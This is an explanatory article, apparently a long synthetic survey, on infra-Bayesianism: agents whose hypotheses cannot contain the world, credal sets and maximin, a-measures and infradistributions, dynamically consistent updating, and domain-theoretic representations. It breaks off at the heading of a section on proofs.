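# Infra-Bayesianism: what has been proved about it and whether it can run efficiently at scale

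## Background: agents whose hypotheses cannot contain the world

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief, learning and choice for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed it since 2020, mainly hoping to prove theorems about how advanced AI systems would behave in a world too complicated for them to model fully. In ordinary Bayesian theory, each hypothesis is a complete probabilistic description of the agent's surroundings. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of such descriptions, and the agent picks the course of action with the best guaranteed result over the whole set. Reasoning with sets of probabilities comes from an older field, imprecise probability. Kosoy and Appel combined this with the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards.

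### The Bayesian learner

An agent and its environment take turns, with the agent choosing an action and the environment returning an observation that carries a numerical reward. Mathematically, an environment is a rule that takes the history of actions and observations, together with the agent's next action, and gives a probability distribution over the next observation. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns an action. A Bayesian agent does not know which environment it faces, so it starts with a class of candidate environments, called hypotheses, and a prior that gives each one a probability. As observations come in, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them well. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the mixture of hypotheses weighted by these updated probabilities.

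Learning theorists measure success by regret, which in the classical theory is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the learner's expected total reward. If a gambler takes a hundred rounds to find the better of two slot machines and then plays only that one, the regret stops growing, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Most classical guarantees rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. When this assumption holds, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins ensures that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the course of action it follows. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses coin flips to show what can happen when the assumption fails. An observer assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias and starts by treating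 all biases as equally likely. The observer's probability of heads on the next flip is then the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, this estimate converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation the observer's assumptions allow.

Now let the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After fifteen flips the observer has seen ten tails and gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65. The next sixteen flips are all heads. The same failure recurs at the end of every run, lasting twice as long each time. More data never corrects it, because the observer gave probability zero to every process except a biased coin.

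Adding the doubling runs to the list of hypotheses would solve the problem for this sequence but not in general. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained the general difficulty in terms of computation. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must be easier to compute than the agent itself, and the agent is therefore "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". A world that contains the agent is at least as complex as the agent, so it cannot fit either. Appel, who writes under the name Diffractor, and Kosoy had already concluded in their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that realizability is only a toy model when the environment is the entire world.

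The standard fallback is an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and ensures only that the learner does nearly as well as the best member of some comparison class. This has worked well for many prediction problems, but progress has been limited for agents that act, as Kosoy and Pathak recount in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). They report that the agnostic problem in reinforcement learning usually requires an infeasible amount of data, and that even learning from labelled examples is often computationally intractable in the agnostic setting when the realizable version is easy. When Appel and Kosoy searched the literature in 2020, the best result they found for passive Bayesian prediction without realizability relied on ergodicity, roughly the assumption that the environment settles into a stable long-run pattern, which the doubling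 runs never do.

### Two players who model each other

This problem is worse when the world contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play a known game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's unknown strategy lies in some class H. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each player gives positive prior probability to the other's actual strategy and plays optimally given those beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. But Alice's optimal strategy, given her uncertainty over H, may lie outside H. If it does, Bob's hypotheses leave out the strategy she is playing.

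*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small class H that contains the best responses to itself. The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting pays a player more in each round whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. H consists of the strategies "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", one for each t, together with the one that never defects first. Whatever prior Alice has over these, her best plan is to cooperate until Bob's defection seems too close and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in H. If H is enlarged to include tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, since a Bayesian agent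 usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models.

The reason is an infinite regress. If Alice predicts Bob by running his program, and his program predicts Alice by running hers, neither computation ends. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that randomising does not easily solve the problem. In matching pennies, each player chooses a side of a coin, and Alice wins if the sides match while Bob wins if they differ. A player who maximises expected reward has reason to randomise only when both sides seem exactly equally good. If the payoffs are shifted by tiny random amounts, exact ties almost never occur, so neither player randomises. But an opponent who has learned to predict a player's choice can exploit it. So the players either fail to learn about each other or fail to act on what they have learned.

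Leike and colleagues nevertheless built a large class with a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended the construction. The class contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal responses to the class. It depends on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that consult the device. The oracle randomises where a definite answer would lead to contradiction. Foster and Young's argument does not apply because the construction does not permit arbitrary perturbations of the rewards. Wyeth and colleagues consider the problem solved, but Kosoy and Pathak, writing a year later, consider it open because they want a general and natural class whose learner belongs to it.

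The two verdicts probably differ because they use different standards for what counts as a solution. The strategies in the 2025 construction are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, but nobody can tell when the guesses have become good. This is enough to prove that mutually consistent beliefs exist, but it does not provide a learner that can be relied on to give a good answer by a deadline. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, 2025) has since used the same kind of oracle for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Its convergence results also require the grain of truth.

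### Sets of probabilities and the guaranteed value

Infra-Bayesianism instead allows hypotheses to be incomplete. This requires a way to represent Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known argument that such uncertainty matters to choice. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution is consistent with both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse.

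A set of distributions does make sense of these choices. Suppose the probability of red is 1/3 and that of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lowest possible chance of winning is then 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue", so anyone who goes by the lowest chance will choose as Ellsberg's subjects did. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein disputed this reading in 2009, arguing that people are applying a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have tampered with the odds.

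A credal set, a term introduced by the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions that represents one state of belief; "convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. Peter Walley built a general statistical theory on sets of this kind in his 1991 book. The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over the distributions in the set, and maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the highest lower expectation. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if by maximin over some credal set. The distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion, which requires that a mixture of two equally attractive options is never worse than either.

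A small case shows the arithmetic. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms, each of which pays 1 on a success and 0 on a failure. All it knows is that arm A succeeds with a probability somewhere in [0.3, 0.7] and arm B with a probability somewhere in [0.4, 0.8]. The lower expectation of A is 0.3 and that of B is 0.4. Maximin picks B and guarantees an average of 0.4 per round, whatever the true probabilities are and even if they change from round to round within the ranges. (An experiment with an implemented agent has used these same two ranges.)

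A Bayesian who spread probability evenly over each range would also pick B, at 0.6 against 0.5. If A's range becomes [0.39, 1], the Bayesian switches to A, at 0.695 against 0.6, while maximin still picks B because its worst case is 0.01 higher. An agent using maximin gives up the higher average in exchange for a guaranteed minimum. Appel and Kosoy speak of "Murphy", an imagined adversary who picks the worst behaviour that a hypothesis allows, and they point out that an agent with no real adversary will do better than the guaranteed minimum.

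Regret changes its meaning accordingly. For a repeated choice of this kind, a robust bandit, Kosoy and Pathak define it over T rounds as

T × V\* − (the learner's expected total reward),

where V\* is the best value that an agent who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee in a single round. With the original ranges V\* is 0.4. A learner who always plays A, while the adversary holds its success rate at 0.3, loses 0.1 per round against this standard, and its regret grows in proportion to T. If the adversary lets A succeed 70% of the time, the same learner has a negative regret, even if B would have succeeded 80% of the time. So the benchmark is lower than the best arm in hindsight. Setting it there is what keeps a regret bound within reach when the environment may do anything inside the set.

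### A hypothesis about half the bits

Kosoy's standard illustration of a partial hypothesis is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits may be anything. The corresponding credal set contains all the distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0. Some make the odd bits coin flips, others make them the binary digits of pi, and others make them a sequence that no computer could generate. An agent with this hypothesis can bet heavily on the even bits and decline bets on the odd ones.

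In the AXRP interview, Filan asked why the agent shouldn't put a probability distribution over the members of the set and remain Bayesian. Kosoy answered that an average of distributions is itself a distribution, so it makes a definite prediction about every odd bit. If the average treats the odd bits as fair coin flips, the agent is certain that half of them will be 1 in the long run, even though it knows nothing about them. Kosoy described Bayesian agents as having "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since they can entertain only hypotheses they can compute.

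Gelb shows how such a belief can cost a bettor money. Two yes-or-no questions each have probability 1/2 of being answered yes. A predictor called Omega picks one of them and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a right guess and loses $1 for a wrong one. The bettor may decline. A Bayesian bettor has one joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's pick, and assumes that its guess doesn't affect the facts. Whichever question Omega picks, yes or no must then have probability at least 1/2, so the bettor expects to gain at least five cents by betting on the likelier answer.

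But Omega foresees the bettor's answers and is also good at answering the questions. The bettor would get both questions right with probability only 1/4, and in every other case Omega asks one that the bettor will get wrong. The real expected result is 1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents per round. An infra-Bayesian bettor holds all the joint distributions of this kind in one credal set. Whatever answers this bettor plans to give, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question the bettor will get wrong, so betting has a negative lower expectation. Declining has a lower expectation of zero, so the bettor declines. The Bayesian could also avoid the loss, but in Gelb's account only by assuming an odd causal structure in which the answers given affect the facts.

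The actual world must still lie inside one of the agent's sets, and Kosoy claims that the agent will then learn this and exploit it. This requirement is much weaker than realizability, since a set can describe the even bits correctly and leave everything else open. It can also be met trivially by the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is always true but gives no useful guarantee. The theory is therefore only as useful as the true and informative hypotheses that people can put into the class.

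### Where the theory came from

Appel and Kosoy published the founding posts in August 2020, after five months of joint work. They say Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel filled in the details of the proofs and wrote everything up. Kosoy was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

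In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gave several reasons for the project. One was to understand what it means for a learning agent to operate when none of its hypotheses describes the world. Another was that any mathematical proof that an AI system is safe would eventually have to deal with non-realizability. The rest concerned situations in which an agent cannot have a complete model even in principle, because it is a physical part of the world it reasons about, it modifies itself, or someone else is predicting it.

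Kosoy was only vaguely familiar with imprecise probability when the idea came, and named the connection with reinforcement learning as the main novelty. Imprecise probability already supplied the sets and the decision rule, and infra-Bayesianism adds a learning theory. The agent has many hypotheses, each a set, and the theorems concern when it learns to do about as well as if it had known the true one from the start. A hypothesis about an environment that responds to actions is called a law, and it assigns to each policy a credal set over the histories that might follow. Kosoy and Appel also had to generalise credal sets to sets of "a-measures", because an agent that updates each distribution separately can end up abandoning its own best plan.

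### Existence, data and computation

A result about such agents can address any of three questions, and settling one often leaves the others open. The existence question is whether any policy has the desired guarantee. The data question, or sample complexity, is how many rounds a learner needs before it does nearly as well as an agent who knew the true law. Theorists usually answer it with a bound on regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with that agent. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the learner loses about 100 units of reward over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

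The remaining question is how long the computation takes. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. For an input of size 60, n³ is 216,000 steps, which a machine doing a billion steps per second finishes in a fraction of a millisecond. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same machine more than thirty-six years. Computer scientists therefore use polynomial time as the rough boundary of what is feasible.

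To show that a problem lies beyond the boundary, they usually prove that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Such a proof therefore shows that the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem in NP can also be solved in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has published a proof since the question arose in 1971, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. Three days later, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported talk of unpublished AI results in mathematics but still described P versus NP as unsolved.

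A learner can sometimes find the right hypothesis from very little data even when the hypotheses are hard to compute. A reader of Gelb's essay gave an example of this as an objection to the argument that an agent cannot learn about things more complex than itself. A hidden function labels graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Under the first hypothesis, the label is the size of the largest group of points that all have lines to one another. Under the second, it is the size of the largest group with no lines between them. Both numbers are NP-hard to compute, but a learner who may choose the graph needs only one observation. It can draw n points, join every pair, and read the label, which is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Kosoy granted the point but called it mostly immaterial. Kosoy found it extremely implausible that people could write down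 a hypothesis class that a learner could feasibly learn and that also contained an exact description of the universe.

A useful definition of an efficient learner has to limit data and computation together. Kosoy and Pathak require that running time be polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description, and that regret grow no faster than T^c times a polynomial in that length, for some fixed c below 1. Requiring only that average regret eventually vanish would be too lenient, because a designer could make an exponential-time learner postpone its slow calculations until it had received enough data for their running time to be polynomial in the amount of data.

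## Theorems about representing and updating beliefs

A small example shows why an agent that uses maximin should not update its credal set in the obvious way, which is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and keep all the results.

### A plan that reverses itself

In an urn like Ellsberg's, one third of the balls are red, a share s are black, and the remaining 2/3 − s are yellow, where s could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone draws a ball. Bet A pays 1 if it is red or yellow, and bet B pays 1 if it is black or yellow.

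Bet A wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − s) = 1 − s, which can be as low as 1/3. Bet B wins with probability s + (2/3 − s) = 2/3, whatever s is. An agent using maximin therefore plans to take B, which has the higher guaranteed probability of winning.

Now suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow before it has to place the bet. Both bets pay 1 on yellow, so the choice between them matters only when the ball is not yellow. But if the agent conditions each distribution separately, bet A now guarantees 1/3, because the probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + s), which is lowest at s = 2/3. Bet B guarantees 0, because the probability of black becomes s/(1/3 + s), which is 0 at s = 0. The agent therefore switches to A. An agent that can foresee this switch knows in advance that it will end up with a guarantee of 1/3 when it could have had 2/3.

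The reversal also occurs when ignorance is less extreme. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, used the same problem with the colours rearranged and let the unknown share vary only between 1/4 and 5/12. In terms of the urn above, the guarantees beforehand are 7/12 for A and 2/3 for B. After "not yellow" they are 4/9 for A and 3/7 for B, so A now has the higher guarantee.

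The problem arises because conditioning ignores the yellow balls, which make up for a shortage of black ones. When there are few black balls there are many yellow ones, and bet B pays on both, so a low s does not hurt it. Once the agent has ruled out yellow, a low s makes B look very bad. Economists use the term dynamic consistency for the requirement that an agent still wants to follow its best plan when a contingency it planned for arises.

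### Keeping the discarded branch in the books

Appel and Kosoy's remedy was to record what each distribution had promised on the branch that the observation ruled out. An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a probability distribution μ scaled by a number λ ≥ 0, together with a constant b ≥ 0. If f is a function that gives each outcome a reward between 0 and 1, the a-measure values it at

a(f) = λE[f] + b,

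where E is the expectation under μ. After an observation, λ records how much probability the distribution had given to what the agent saw, and b records the expected reward on the branches that have dropped out. An ordinary probability distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0.

In the urn problem, each value of s gives one a-measure. The agent strikes out yellow and leaves the other probabilities as they were, 1/3 on red and s on black. Yellow had probability 2/3 − s and would have paid 1, so 2/3 − s goes into the offset:

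a(f) = (1/3) f(red) + s f(black) + (2/3 − s).

Bet A has f(red) = 1 and f(black) = 0, which gives 1 − s, or 1/3 in the worst case. Bet B has f(red) = 0 and f(black) = 1, which gives 2/3 for every s. These worst-case values equal the original guarantees, and the agent still prefers B.

### Infradistributions

The lower expectation of f over a set of a-measures is the smallest value that any member of the set assigns to f. Two different sets can have the same lower expectation for every f, in which case no decision can depend on which one the agent holds. Most of the conditions in the definition of an infradistribution serve to select the largest set to represent each family of sets with the same lower expectations.

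These conditions are easy to picture when there is only one possible outcome. The reward function f is then a number between 0 and 1, and an a-measure is a straight line, λf + b, with slope λ and intercept b. The lower expectation at each f is the height of the lowest line there. For example, if the lines are 1.5f and 0.5f + 0.5, the lower expectation is 1.5f up to f = 1/2 and 0.5f + 0.5 after that.

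The set must be nonempty, or there would be no smallest value. It must be closed and convex, because adding limits and mixtures of lines never moves the lower edge. Appel and Kosoy defined limits using the weak topology, in which two distributions over histories are close if they differ only in the very distant future. They thought this suited non-realizability, because a hypothesis can then approach the truth by being accurate over longer and longer periods without ever matching it exactly.

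The set must also be upper complete, which means that it contains everything that could be added without lowering the edge. Defining this requires objects slightly more general than a-measures. For example, the line 1 − f has a negative slope but stays at or above zero for every f between 0 and 1. Adding it to 1.5f gives 0.5f + 1, which is an a-measure and never falls below 1.5f in that range. Adding an a-measure to 1.5f could not give 0.5f + 1, because adding an a-measure never reduces the slope. Appel and Kosoy therefore allow sa-measures, whose measure may be negative in places as long as the constant b is at least as large as the total negative part.

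Only the set's minimal points, those that cannot be obtained by adding a nonzero sa-measure to another member, affect lower expectations. The definition requires every minimal point to be an a-measure, so that the negative parts never influence a decision and a higher reward in some outcome never makes the agent value the whole prospect less. It also requires the lower expectation to be uniformly continuous, so that a small enough change in rewards produces only a small change in value. Many of the proofs use a stronger version of this condition, which sets an upper bound on λ across the minimal points.

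Finally, the set is normalised, meaning that a reward of 0 everywhere has lower expectation 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has lower expectation 1. The two example lines are normalised because their lower edge runs from 0 to 1. A set that meets every condition except normalisation is called an inframeasure. The agent can turn it into an infradistribution by shifting and rescaling, unless the constant rewards 0 and 1 have the same lower expectation. In that case, no reward the agent could earn would improve its worst case, and normalisation fails, just as conditioning on an event of probability zero fails in ordinary probability.

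### The duality theorem

An infradistribution determines a functional h, which takes a reward function f and returns its lower expectation. Appel and Kosoy proved that this functional carries all the information in the set. Let the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as a finite set or the space of infinite bit strings, and consider continuous reward functions with values between 0 and 1. For every infradistribution, h has four properties:

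- it is monotone, so h(f) ≥ h(f′) whenever f pays at least as much as f′ in every outcome;
- it is concave, so h(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ p h(f) + (1 − p) h(f′) for any p between 0 and 1;
- it is uniformly continuous;
- h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

Conversely, every functional with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, which consists of all sa-measures that give every f a value of at least h(f). In the one-outcome picture, the functional is a concave curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the infradistribution is the set of all straight lines that stay on or above it. The theorem relies on the fact that a concave curve is the lower edge of the lines above it. In convex analysis, Legendre–Fenchel duality extends this fact to infinitely many dimensions. Appel expected that convex analysts had already proved the supporting results about minimal points in greater generality.

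Concavity is another form of Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion. It arises because the worst case for one prospect may be a good case for another.

A probability distribution corresponds to a functional that is linear, monotone and normalised. The functional of an infradistribution differs only in being concave instead of linear, which is why so much of probability theory carries over. Appel and Kosoy usually define an operation on functionals, where the definition takes one line, and then work out its effect on the sets. A crisp infradistribution, which comes from a credal set alone, lies between a probability distribution and a general infradistribution. Its functional h need not be linear, but scaling all rewards by a constant, or adding a constant to all of them, does the same to h.

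### Mixing hypotheses and pooling them

An agent can combine infradistributions in two ways, depending on whether it has probabilities for its hypotheses. If it does, it takes a mixture, and the lower expectation of f is the weighted average of the lower expectations under the separate hypotheses. Murphy can choose the worst member of each set but cannot change the weights. If the agent has no such probabilities, it takes the closed convex hull of the union of the sets. Murphy can then choose the hypothesis as well, so the lower expectation of f is the smallest of the separate ones.

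Suppose one hypothesis puts a coin's probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.4 and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.9. An equal mixture puts it between 0.4 and 0.65, so a bet on heads has at least a 0.4 chance of winning and a bet on tails at least 0.35. The union allows anything from 0.2 to 0.9, which lowers those minimums to 0.2 for heads and 0.1 for tails. An agent's prior over laws is a mixture, while each law contains Knightian uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds all its agent's beliefs from single a-measures using mixtures and unions, and stores only the extreme minimal points.

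### The update rule

Let L be the likelihood of the observation, a function that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. In the urn problem L is 1 on red and black and 0 on yellow. Let g be the reward the agent would have received in each outcome if it had not made the observation. For any reward function f, write f ★ g for Lf + (1 − L)g, which pays f where the observation occurs and g where it doesn't. The updated functional is

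h′(f) = [h(f ★ g) − h(0 ★ g)] / [h(1 ★ g) − h(0 ★ g)].

This update multiplies each measure in the underlying set by L, adds the expected value of g on the discarded part to the offset, and then shifts and rescales everything to restore normalisation. L must be continuous. This condition is met for an agent with finitely many actions and observations, because the function that marks the histories with a given finite beginning is continuous in the relevant topology.

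In the urn problem, both bets pay 1 on yellow, so g = 1 there. A reward of 0 on red and black then guarantees an expected value of only 0, because the share of yellow could be 0, while a reward of 1 guarantees 1. The denominator is therefore 1, and the normalised values are still 1/3 for bet A and 2/3 for bet B.

The update is dynamically consistent. The terms h(0 ★ g) and h(1 ★ g) do not depend on f, and the denominator is positive whenever the update is possible, so h′(f) ≥ h′(f₁) exactly when h(f ★ g) ≥ h(f₁ ★ g). An agent comparing two ways to continue after the observation therefore ranks them as it would have ranked the corresponding complete plans beforehand, provided that both plans prescribe the same actions on the other branches.

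For a single probability distribution μ, the rule is Bayes' rule. The functional is then linear, so the expected value of (1 − L)g cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. This leaves the expectation of Lf divided by the expectation of L, which is the ordinary conditional expectation of f. Rewards on other branches make no difference to a Bayesian because expected reward is a sum over branches. Worst-case expected reward does not split this way, since the distribution that is worst on one branch may give high rewards on another.

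Appel and Kosoy also proved that two successive updates with the same g are equivalent to a single update on both observations, and that a mixture of hypotheses obeys an analogue of Bayes' theorem. Under this analogue, the agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by that hypothesis's denominator in the formula above. In the Bayesian case, the denominator is the probability of the observation. In general, it is the difference between what the agent could guarantee with full reward on the observed branch and what it could guarantee with none there. If this difference is zero under a hypothesis, the hypothesis's weight falls to zero.

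### The price of consistency

If yellow pays nothing, the bets are just on red and on black. Before the update, red guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees 0. After "not yellow", with g = 0, the denominator is the smallest possible probability of red or black, which is 1/3, so the updated values are 1 for red and 0 for black. The value of 1 means that a bet on red had the same guarantee in advance as a prize for anything but yellow, not that the agent is sure of red. The urn and the observation are the same as before, but the agent now prefers red because of what a yellow ball would have paid.

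The weights of hypotheses can also move in opposite directions depending on what yellow pays. Suppose an agent starts with equal weight on the hypothesis that s is unknown and on a rival under which s is exactly 1/3. If yellow pays 1, the stakes are 1 under the unknown-share hypothesis and 2/3 under the rival, so the weights become 3/5 and 2/5. If yellow pays nothing, the stakes are 1/3 and 2/3, and the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. A Bayesian would find it strange that the prizes affect which hypothesis the evidence favours. These weights serve to rank plans and are not degrees of belief in the usual sense.

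Hanany and Klibanoff showed that an agent that keeps to its original plan must sometimes let its updated beliefs depend on the choice it faces. Their rules use no offsets. They apply Bayes' rule to a subset of the distributions, chosen so that the original plan remains optimal. In the plain urn problem, a single updated distribution with equal chances for the two remaining colours works for both versions of the bets. Hanany and Klibanoff then added a third option that pays 19/36 on either of those colours. To keep to its plan, the agent must now give the known colour a probability of at least 19/36 in one version and at most 17/36 in the other, and no single updated set meets both requirements.

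The agent must also know its own plan for the branches it never reached. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with two environments in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

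| Says on heads / on tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" / "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" / "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" / "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "tails" / "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. After the coin lands heads, conditioning each environment separately makes the two words look equally good, because both environments gave heads the same probability and each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. With offsets of 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, the agent can tell that "tails" still guarantees 0.5, while "heads" guarantees only 0.25.

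But suppose the agent's plan had been to say "heads" every time. When the coin lands heads, the offsets are now 0 and 0.25, and "heads" scores 0.25 against 0. When it lands tails, the two words tie. The agent therefore has no reason on either branch to depart from this plan, even though it guarantees only half of what the agent could have had. The update rule keeps the agent on a good plan once it has one, but the agent still has to compare complete policies to find that plan. The rule doesn't reduce the computation this takes, because the offsets include the plan's value on every branch that has been ruled out.

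Economists who are unwilling to accept this have given up something else. The axioms in *A rule for updating ambiguous beliefs* lead to separate conditioning, and one of those axioms is that preferences after an event do not depend on what would have happened otherwise. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, also ignore the unrealised branches, and they avoid any change of preference by working backwards from the end of the problem. Their agents may care about when uncertainty resolves, even if the news can't affect anything they do. Research on the question continues with *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), which examines when worst-case decisions made after an observation bring in beliefs that the decision maker did not hold before it.

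Kosoy has said that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published the correct update rule in a 1993 article. The article describes beliefs as orderings of actions, without a-measures or functionals, but Kosoy considers the result equivalent. Hanany and Klibanoff seem to contradict Kosoy. They attribute to the same article the maximum-likelihood rule, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability, and they count it among the rules that reverse plans.

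The urn example suggests how both statements can be right. Maximum likelihood keeps only s = 2/3, which gives 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. These are the infra-Bayesian values when yellow pays 1. When yellow pays nothing, maximum likelihood still gives black the higher value, although the agent had planned to bet on red. So in this problem, maximum likelihood is the infra-Bayesian rule with g always set to the best possible reward. Kosoy probably meant the general family of rules in the 1993 article, which allows any reward on the missing branch, while Hanany and Klibanoff probably meant this one member of it.

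### Beliefs as partial information

A computer can handle an infradistribution only through finite approximations. Domain theory, the branch of mathematics that describes unfinished computations, gives a way to define a good approximation. A domain is a collection of objects ordered by how much information they contain. For infinite bit strings, the empty string is at the bottom because the computation has produced no digits, the finite initial segments are above it, and the complete strings are at the top. A function between domains is Scott-continuous if adding information to its input never removes information from its output, and if its value at the limit of a growing sequence of approximations is the limit of its values along the sequence.

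In 2021 Appel worked out how infradistributions fit this picture. A smaller credal set is more informative, so the set of all distributions is at the bottom of the ordering and single distributions are at the top. The agent combines two compatible pieces of information by intersecting their credal sets. As a set shrinks, its lower expectations rise or stay the same.

The fit with domain theory depends on a convergence theorem, because domain theory uses functions that may be discontinuous, while the original definition of infradistributions covered only continuous ones. In ordinary probability, if a sequence of functions with values between 0 and 1 converges at every point, its expectations converge as well. This can fail for infradistributions. For example, under the set of all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, the lower expectation of a continuous function is its minimum. In one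 sequence, each function equals 1 except for a narrow V-shaped dip to 0, and the dips move towards the left end of the interval as they shrink. Every function in the sequence has lower expectation 0, but the limit is the constant 1, which has lower expectation 1. Appel proved that the expectations do converge for increasing sequences, which is the case Scott continuity requires.

Appel then showed that inframeasures over a suitable domain form a domain of the same kind. A programmer could therefore, in principle, define data types that refer to uncertainty about themselves. At the time, nobody knew whether any of the well-behaved families of domains had the corresponding property for ordinary probability distributions, a question called the Jung–Tix problem. *Finite-valuation approximable structures* (2026) has since solved it, and *Probabilistic Powerdomains of Pointed FS-Domains are FS-Domains*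 (2026) proved the property for one of the standard families. These results remove part of the advantage that Appel saw in infradistributions, though infradistributions still preserve a lattice-like structure that spaces of ordinary distributions lack.

*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) develops a more detailed theory of credal sets. It represents an event by two disjoint regions, one where the event definitely holds and one where it definitely fails, so an observer can refine the description of the event as well as the set of distributions. Each credal set gives each event an interval from its lower to its upper probability, and the map from sets to intervals is Scott-continuous. If the credal set is a polytope, computing the interval requires only its corners.

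They also derived exact bounds for Bayes' rule with imprecise inputs. The updated probability of a hypothesis rises with its prior probability and with the likelihood of the evidence under it, and falls with the likelihood of the evidence under the alternative, so the bounds occur at the endpoints of the input ranges. For example, if the prior is between 0.1 and 0.2, the likelihood under the hypothesis is between 0.8 and 0.9, and the likelihood under the alternative is between 0.1 and 0.3, then the updated probability is between about 0.23 and 0.69.

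However, this framework conditions each distribution separately. After learning "not yellow", it gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1 and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. An agent that chose by the lower probabilities would abandon bet B, as in the original problem. Edalat and colleagues therefore provide a computable foundation for crisp beliefs, but not for the offsets that keep a plan consistent.

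Appel had hoped that programmers would be able to work with inframeasures in Haskell, a programming language whose data types are domains. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a language written inside Haskell for working with credal sets. The main difficulty was that the order of operations matters. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a fair coin matches a coin about which nothing is known. The guaranteed expected payoff is 0 if Murphy can settle the unknown coin after seeing the fair one, and 1/2 if Murphy has to go first. Appel and Kosoy's product of infradistributions depends on order in the same way. Liell-Cock and Staton name each source of uncertainty and treat its unknown probability as one fixed parameter, so the order doesn't matter and the answer is 1/2.

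### Where the proofs are

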